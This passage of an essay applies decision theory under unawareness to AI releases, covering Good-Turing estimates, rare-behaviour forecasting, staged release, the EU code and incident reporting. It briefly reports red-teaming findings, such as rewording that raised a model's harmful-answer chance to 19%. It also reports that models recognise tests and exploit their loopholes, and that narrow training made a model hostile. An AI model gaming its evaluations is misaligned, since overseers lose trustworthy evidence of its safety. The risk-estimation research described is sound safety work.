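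Their more serious example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it at anything near the necessary scale, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might prefer it to doing nothing in every scenario she can describe and still reasonably decide against it because of the scenarios she can't. Suppose the described scenarios have a total probability of 0.9 and an average benefit of 10 units, and doing nothing is worth 0. Geoengineering then breaks even if the average value of "something else" is −90, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. If she refuses, and is maximising expected value, she must think the undescribed outcomes are worse than −90 on average, though the calculation can't establish whether they are.

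Steele and Stefánsson also propose a constraint on such numbers. If the only change between now and some later date is that you become aware of more possibilities, your probability now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have then. Suppose you give sun 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some other weather 0.2. You can reasonably expect that when you find out what the other weather is, your probability for it will either rise to 0.3 or fall to 0.1, with equal chances. If you expect it to rise to 0.3 on average, you should give it 0.3 already. Otherwise someone who knew how you planned to change your probabilities could offer you a series of bets that you would accept one by one but that would lose you money overall.

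An AI developer could use this to check its estimate of unlisted harms. If it has raised the estimate after each of its last five releases and expects to raise it again, the present estimate is too low.

A similar rule applies to judging how good or bad an outcome would be. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) gives the example of a person deciding whether to have a child, who suspects that parenthood has aspects she can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson advise her to ask how someone just like her, but more aware, would value it. If she thinks that person is equally likely to value it at −100 or +20, she should value it at −40, provided that she expects only her values to change and not her probabilities. They accept that the principle may rarely apply, because it requires some idea of what the better-informed person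 would say. Someone who knows very little about what she might be missing may have no such idea.

### Induction from past unawareness

The suspicion that one's list of possibilities is incomplete can't come from the list itself. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) extended the standard models of games to players who don't know all the possible moves, and proved that a player in such a model can't believe that he is unaware of something. He believes whatever is true in every course of the game that he considers possible, and the missing moves don't appear in any of them.

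They argue that people reach the belief by induction instead. Everyone has become aware of things they had never considered, so it will probably happen again. People also see that others are unaware of things, and have little reason to think they are the only exception. The share buyer who knows of an innovation that the seller has missed might reasonably wonder what the seller knows that he doesn't.

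This argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that there is something I am unaware of. A stronger version exists for science, because scientists have left unusually good records of which theories they considered.

### Stanford on unconceived alternatives

Philosophers had long argued that since so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford based a similar argument on scientists' record of thinking up theories. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the ones they considered. Stanford argued that it repeatedly wasn't, and that scientists had failed to think of alternatives that fit the evidence of their time about as well and that later scientists accepted.

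Stanford's main cases are theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. August Weismann later considered this, but assumed that cells become skin or muscle because each receives a different portion of that material. He missed the possibility, now the accepted view, that nearly all cells keep the full set and use different parts of it.

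One reply is that science has changed. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that scientific output has grown exponentially, so most scientific work is recent, while the famous failures mostly date from when there were few scientists. A larger community with better methods should miss fewer possibilities. Stanford answers that professional science may have become more conservative, because researchers now need their peers' approval for funding and publication.

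Other critics, such as Anjan Chakravartty, accept that there may be better theories nobody has thought of but doubt that this matters so much. Later theories often keep important parts of earlier ones, so a scientist may be right to rely on those parts even if she hasn't thought of the theory that will replace hers. Stanford's cases also can't show how often people miss a better theory, because they come from theories that scientists later replaced. To find out, one would also have to count the theories that have lasted, and even then one couldn't tell which of those will be replaced next.

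The appeal to a large, mature science is a weak reply in the case of AI, because the systems have existed for only a few years and developers replace them every few months. In the study of emergent misalignment, for example, nobody had proposed the correct outcome before an accident revealed it. The reply that much existing knowledge survives new discoveries is stronger. Discovering that narrow training can make a model hostile did not overturn what researchers knew about how training reduces prediction error.

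### What past surprises support

Having been surprised before is a good reason to expect more surprises, at least in a field that is still changing. But it doesn't show whether the next surprise will be good or bad, or how large it will be.

Some of the surprises in language models so far have been good and others bad. Writing out the steps made models far better at arithmetic problems, and a mother used a chatbot to find a diagnosis that 17 doctors had missed. But training models on insecure code led them to give hostile answers, and people grieved when a chatbot was discontinued. Someone who expects the next surprise to be a wonderful new use and someone who expects a disaster can both cite this record, and both would accept that past surprises are a reason to expect more.

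Unforeseen outcomes add their probability times their average value to the total expected value. Evidence of past surprises can raise that probability close to 1, but it doesn't change the average value, which could be slightly positive or hugely negative.

One can try to estimate the average from how past surprises turned out. Steele and Stefánsson think that a policymaker may judge the unknown effects of geoengineering to be negative because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt nature and society. This argument is legitimate, but it relies on an extra premise about the record, which is hard to interpret. Disasters get investigated, while an unforeseen benefit may be spread over millions of people who never trace it to its cause. The estimate also depends on which cases count as similar, since the record for new software looks quite different from the record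 for animals released to control pests.

The size of a surprise is even harder to estimate, because rare extremes can dominate the average. If each surprise independently has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, 20 surprises will include no catastrophe 82% of the time. A developer that has had 20 minor surprises has therefore learned little about whether the risk is 1% or zero. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how often new kinds of event will occur, but not how much a new kind will matter.

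If releasing a model will have effects that nobody has thought of, so will withholding it or letting a competitor release one first. Expecting surprises is therefore a reason for caution only if one option is likely to have more or worse surprises than the others.

### Whether unforeseen effects cancel out

*Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) suggests that people who know their awareness is limited can use precaution as a rule of thumb when bad surprises are possible. This rule suits cases where the bad surprises come mainly from one option, such as putting a new chemical into rivers. It helps less when both options could go badly wrong in unknown ways, as in the choice between geoengineering and letting the climate warm.

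A common alternative is to base decisions only on foreseen effects and assume that the unforeseen ones cancel out. If an unforeseen gain of any size is exactly as likely as an unforeseen loss of that size, the expected value of unforeseen effects is zero, however large they may be.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined when it is justified to assume that unforeseen effects cancel out. Small acts can have enormous consequences. Holding someone up for a few seconds may change when they conceive a child, and so which child is born, and that child might become a tyrant or prevent one from taking power. Greaves thinks these effects cancel in expectation, because we have no more reason to think that delaying the person will lead to a tyrant than to think that not delaying them will.

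She calls this simple cluelessness and contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving money for anti-malaria bed nets saves children's lives. It may also change population size, economic growth and government spending on health, and there are reasons to think each change would be good and reasons to think it would be bad. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out just because we don't know whether the total is good or bad.

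Anthony DiGiovanni extended this argument to unawareness in a series of essays in 2025. He considers people who want to do what is best for everyone, including everyone who will live in the far future. For them, the consequences nobody has thought of may far outweigh the foreseen ones. DiGiovanni argues that they can't assume the good and bad unforeseen consequences cancel out, because they know something relevant about what they are missing, for instance that certain kinds of consequence are easier to notice than others. This information removes the reason to treat the good and bad as equal, but doesn't show which is greater. He therefore thinks they should use a range of values rather than a single number.

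Suppose the foreseen effects of funding a research project are worth 10 units more than those of not funding it. If the unforeseen effects cancel out, the project is worth funding. But if their expected value could reasonably be anything from −50 to +50, the total advantage of funding lies somewhere between −40 and +60, and neither choice comes out better. DiGiovanni concludes that, for many of the decisions such people face, concern for the total consequences gives no guidance.

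The need to choose isn't evidence about what the effects will be, since we could choose by tossing a coin and learn nothing about them. Many people find this hard to accept because we have to do something, and doing nothing is also a choice with unforeseen effects.

A better reply is that the range of probabilities needn't be so wide. On de Canson's view, people often know something useful about possibilities they can't name. *Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, also represents a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of one, and in its model the set generally shrinks as she becomes aware of more possibilities. Thinking harder about what might be missing could then make some undecidable choices decidable. DiGiovanni can answer that a track record of good judgement covers goals whose results people have lived to see, and that nobody has a track record of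 improving the far future.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how far ahead one needs to predict. A company that wants to know whether an update will harm its users within a year can learn from earlier updates and find out fairly soon whether it was right. It may well have evidence about whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance, so it would be careless to assume that they cancel out, and treating them as completely unknowable would waste that evidence. A government that wants to know whether faster AI development will be good for people in 500 years has no earlier case to learn from, so DiGiovanni's objection is much harder to answer.

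## Finding and preparing for effects nobody has listed

A company that wants to learn from its earlier releases needs some idea of how much its list of effects leaves out. Philosophers of unawareness explain why the list is probably incomplete, but they don't estimate how much is missing. Statisticians can sometimes do so using the record of what has already happened.

### Estimating the chance of something new

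*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. After *n* draws, there is some chance that the next ball will have a colour she hasn't seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good published the standard method for estimating it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes.

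She can estimate it without knowing how many colours there are. Any one of her *n* draws could have come last. It would then have been a surprise only if no other draw had the same colour, so only if that colour appears exactly once in her notes. If *f*<sub>1</sub> colours appear exactly once, then *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* draws would have been surprises in last place, which suggests that

chance that the next draw is new ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*.

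Suppose a company has sorted 1,000 incident reports about its chatbot into kinds, and 25 kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 25 / 1,000, so the next report has about a 2.5% chance of being of a new kind. The chance that at least one of the next 40 is new is about 64%. The company still doesn't know how many kinds it is missing, because 25 kinds that each account for one report in a thousand would give the same 2.5% chance as 25,000 kinds that each account for one in a million.

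Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the same estimate to work out how often a model will invent facts. They cite a proof that the estimate's error, with *n* observations from any distribution, is very probably no more than roughly 1/√*n*. For 1,000 reports, that limit is about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself, though the typical error in this example would be under one point.

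The proof assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but incident reports meet neither condition. A news story about one harm prompts other people to report the same harm, and a new model or a new group of users changes what can go wrong. Reports collected before April 2025 could have helped OpenAI estimate how often earlier kinds of surprises from ChatGPT would recur, but not predict the effects of the update that made it flatter users.

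Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, make a similar point about AI systems that generate possible discoveries, check them and retrain on the successes. The Good-Turing estimate measures how varied the current batch is, not how much remains undiscovered. A system that has learned to repeat its early successes may produce every result more than once, which makes the estimate zero even if the system has missed most of what there is to find.

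The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides reports into kinds. It is 100% if she treats every report with different wording as its own kind, and zero if she files them all under "harm to a user". Reasonable analysts will choose something in between, but one who splits bad medical advice into drugs, diet and surgery will get a higher estimate than one who counts it as a single kind.

The estimate also does not measure severity. A harmless oddity and a mass poisoning each count as one new kind. People report only the harms they notice, so the estimate leaves out cases where a chatbot has gradually convinced a user of something false.

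### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Tests miss some failures because they are rare. A developer might try 1,000 requests before release, and users then send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply extreme-value statistics to this problem. Engineers use the same methods to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

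A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refused in a test may still get instructions for a poison, say, once in a million tries. Jones and colleagues measure this probability, *p*, for every test request. They use the ten highest values to extrapolate the highest value among many more requests. Under fairly general conditions, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest request by the same factor, so −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

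Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a *p* of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a *p* of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that saw no harmful answers in testing could therefore expect some soon after release.

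The main experiments used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were minor in absolute terms. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

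To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the chance of any harmful answer with less computation than repeated sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much likelier it is than the original to give each answer. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and it is 5,000 times likelier than the original to give each of those. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

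Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading a single answer can be. Llama 3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. After 10,000 answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Phi-4, another small model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but rewording the question raised the chance to 19%. Even so, estimates from 30% of a large set of reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the rest quite well.

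Both methods work only for a behaviour that somebody has already named, because the researchers need a rule for deciding which answers count. In early 2025 a developer could have forecast how often its chatbot would praise a dangerous plan, but only if it had thought to check for such praise. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would keep sending the same sorts of request, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion is a factor of a million.

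### Using one model to explore another

A developer can also ask a model to suggest what to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one, and writes the instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards proposals too similar to earlier tasks. The subject attempts the rest, and the program records what the subject can and can't do.

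When OpenAI's GPT-4o both proposed and attempted the tasks, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. People judged 92.2% of the tasks they reviewed to be clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less so on very difficult tasks. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations.

About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete. This figure resembles a Good-Turing estimate and shares its weakness, since it describes only the kinds of task that GPT-4o tends to propose. When Lu and colleagues made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist, it covered many of the same areas but also found some that GPT-4o had missed. One of its tasks was to design a language for a species that navigates by echoes. A developer would therefore do better to use several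 models as scientists than to run one for longer.

Even several models could share a blind spot, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. A model may also fail to recognise a correct answer to a problem it can't solve. The experiments used single text exchanges with a finished model, so they couldn't have revealed that people grow attached to a chatbot over months, or that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model hostile. A program could search for either effect, but only if someone first thought to include long relationships or further training.

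### What evaluations can't rule out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that all current evaluations can miss capabilities. Poor elicitation can hide a capability that a model has. In one computer security evaluation they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of common software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them over several attempts.

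In that case, the evaluators at least knew what they were looking for. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators must choose which capabilities to investigate, so they will probably overlook some threats. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological danger that no human expert has considered, and nobody would have written a test for it.

This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but it applies less to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can't plan to use a capability he hasn't thought of. Evaluators therefore only need to think of more misuses than attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could be possible in principle but think evaluators are far from it today. This reasoning doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and might discover the danger itself, or harms that nobody intends, such as dependence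 on a chatbot.

Testing has also become less reliable for known threats. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Releasing a model in stages

Tests will miss some effects, so a developer can limit how many people use a model before those effects are discovered. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for this reason. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that companies decide how widely to release a model based on its assessed risk, and repeat the assessment if important new information emerges later.

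One small pilot is not enough to find rare harms. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 20,000. A pilot with 10,000 users has only a 39% chance of including at least one case. If the company then opens the model to 100 million people, about 5,000 will be harmed. An intermediate stage of 100,000 users would produce about five cases, which the company could notice if it was looking for them.

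Releasing a model in stages works less well for effects that need time or scale to appear. People became attached to GPT-4o over months, and many realized how attached they were only when OpenAI withdrew it. One student using a chatbot to write essays doesn't undermine a school's assessments, but a whole class might. Early users can also be unrepresentative, and the small trial of the flattering update looked good. A company that publishes a model's weights can't go back a stage, because people will keep their copies.

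### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in 2025, is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must assess four specified risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They must also list other large-scale risks the model could pose, using lessons from incidents, near misses and monitoring. Some of their tests must be open-ended, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours".

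Companies must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments were. This applies the argument that someone who has often been surprised should expect more surprises.

The duty to look beyond the list is limited. The code requires the open-ended tests as part of analysing risks that the company has already identified, so a company could comply by looking for surprises only around those risks. The code also covers only large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, which probably excludes grief over a discontinued chatbot.

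After release, companies must keep monitoring the model. The code suggests collecting users' feedback, setting up anonymous reporting channels and watching social media for patterns of use. It also generally requires companies to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators may have different ideas about what to look for, an advantage that a second scientist model also provided.

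The experts who led the drafting also wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow the latest developments and think about what they meant for its work, and recommended a unit to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the code could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopted it widely, but there is little evidence yet of whether it does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could begin enforcing them only a year later.

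### Incident reporting

Monitoring by one company helps others only if they learn the results. The EU code and two American state laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the state laws.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
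| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

New York's law will apply to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

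*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 70% to 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce that risk. The survey did not test whether these measures work.

For unforeseen effects, the definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. California's "critical safety incidents" include, for example, a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. A wave of delusions among users would probably not qualify, whereas the EU code explicitly mentions mental health. Even under the EU code, the deadline starts only when a company learns that its model was involved, which could take years if the psychological harm develops slowly.

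Broad definitions of reportable harm would produce many trivial reports, and regulators might overlook the important ones. But if the law accepts only reports of harms that legislators have listed, new kinds of harm will not appear in the records, and a Good-Turing estimate based on those records will be misleadingly low. A sensible compromise would be to set strict deadlines for reporting listed harms and provide an open channel, without penalties, for reporting anything that seems strange.

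### Collingridge's dilemma

Staged release and monitoring are both attempts to deal with a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

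Collingridge did not conclude that people should try harder to predict. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

By that standard, a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is better than most technologies. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update after three days, and nobody could have redesigned the world's roads that quickly. Users' habits are harder to change. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it soon had to bring it back. Published weights are harder still, because the developer can't correct other people's copies. How serious the dilemma is therefore depends a lot on how a company releases a model and how long people have relied on it.

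### Precaution and the cost of delay

One response is to wait. The code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too limited for a complete assessment. The case for precaution is strongest when an effect could be very large and irreversible, because a society can't recover from a catastrophe that ends it, whereas it can make up for a delayed benefit later.

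The opposing argument is that delaying a release also forfeits benefits, including those nobody has foreseen. Before ChatGPT's release, nobody could have listed the diagnosis that 17 doctors missed among the benefits a delay would forfeit. People harmed by a product may know it and sue, but people who would have benefited from a delayed one never find out. But companies earn money from an early release and bear only part of any harm it causes, so they also have reasons to underestimate the risks.

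Whether to delay a model's release depends on how much the developer would learn in the meantime. Suppose the model would bring 10 units of benefit a year and has a 5% chance of causing 300 units of harm. The expected harm is 15 units. Waiting a year gives up 10 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it gives at least a two-thirds chance of finding and preventing the harm. If the harm would be 3,000 units, a chance of about 7% is enough.

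If an effect appears only when people use the model, however, keeping the model in the laboratory for a year may reveal nothing. The pause would then delay both the harm and the benefits. Several of the surprises about ChatGPT appeared only once people used it, and a limited release would have been more informative than a pause. A pause can still help if people use it to develop better tests or prepare for whatever goes wrong.

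### Resilience

Another approach is to get better at coping with harm, whatever its cause. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that prevention works only for dangers people can predict. For the rest, he recommended resilience, the ability to recover from a setback and learn from it.

Institutions can prepare for threats they haven't identified. A bank whose software can easily switch encryption methods can respond if any one method is broken, whether by a person or an AI. A hospital with spare beds is better prepared for an epidemic, whatever its source. Schools that already examined some students orally had less to fear from chatbots that write essays, though they had adopted oral exams for other reasons.

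Unlike delay, resilience doesn't give up a model's benefits, foreseen or unforeseen. But it costs money now, and spare hospital beds look wasteful in every year without an epidemic. It also works only if people notice the harm and survive it. Spare capacity would not help a society recover from extinction, or from permanently losing control of its AI systems.

For most effects of chatbots so far, gradual release with good monitoring and general resilience looks better than a long delay, because the effects appeared when people used the chatbots, and companies could reverse many of them. The case for waiting is much stronger before a developer publishes the weights of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because a mistake could do enormous harm and nobody could recall the weights.
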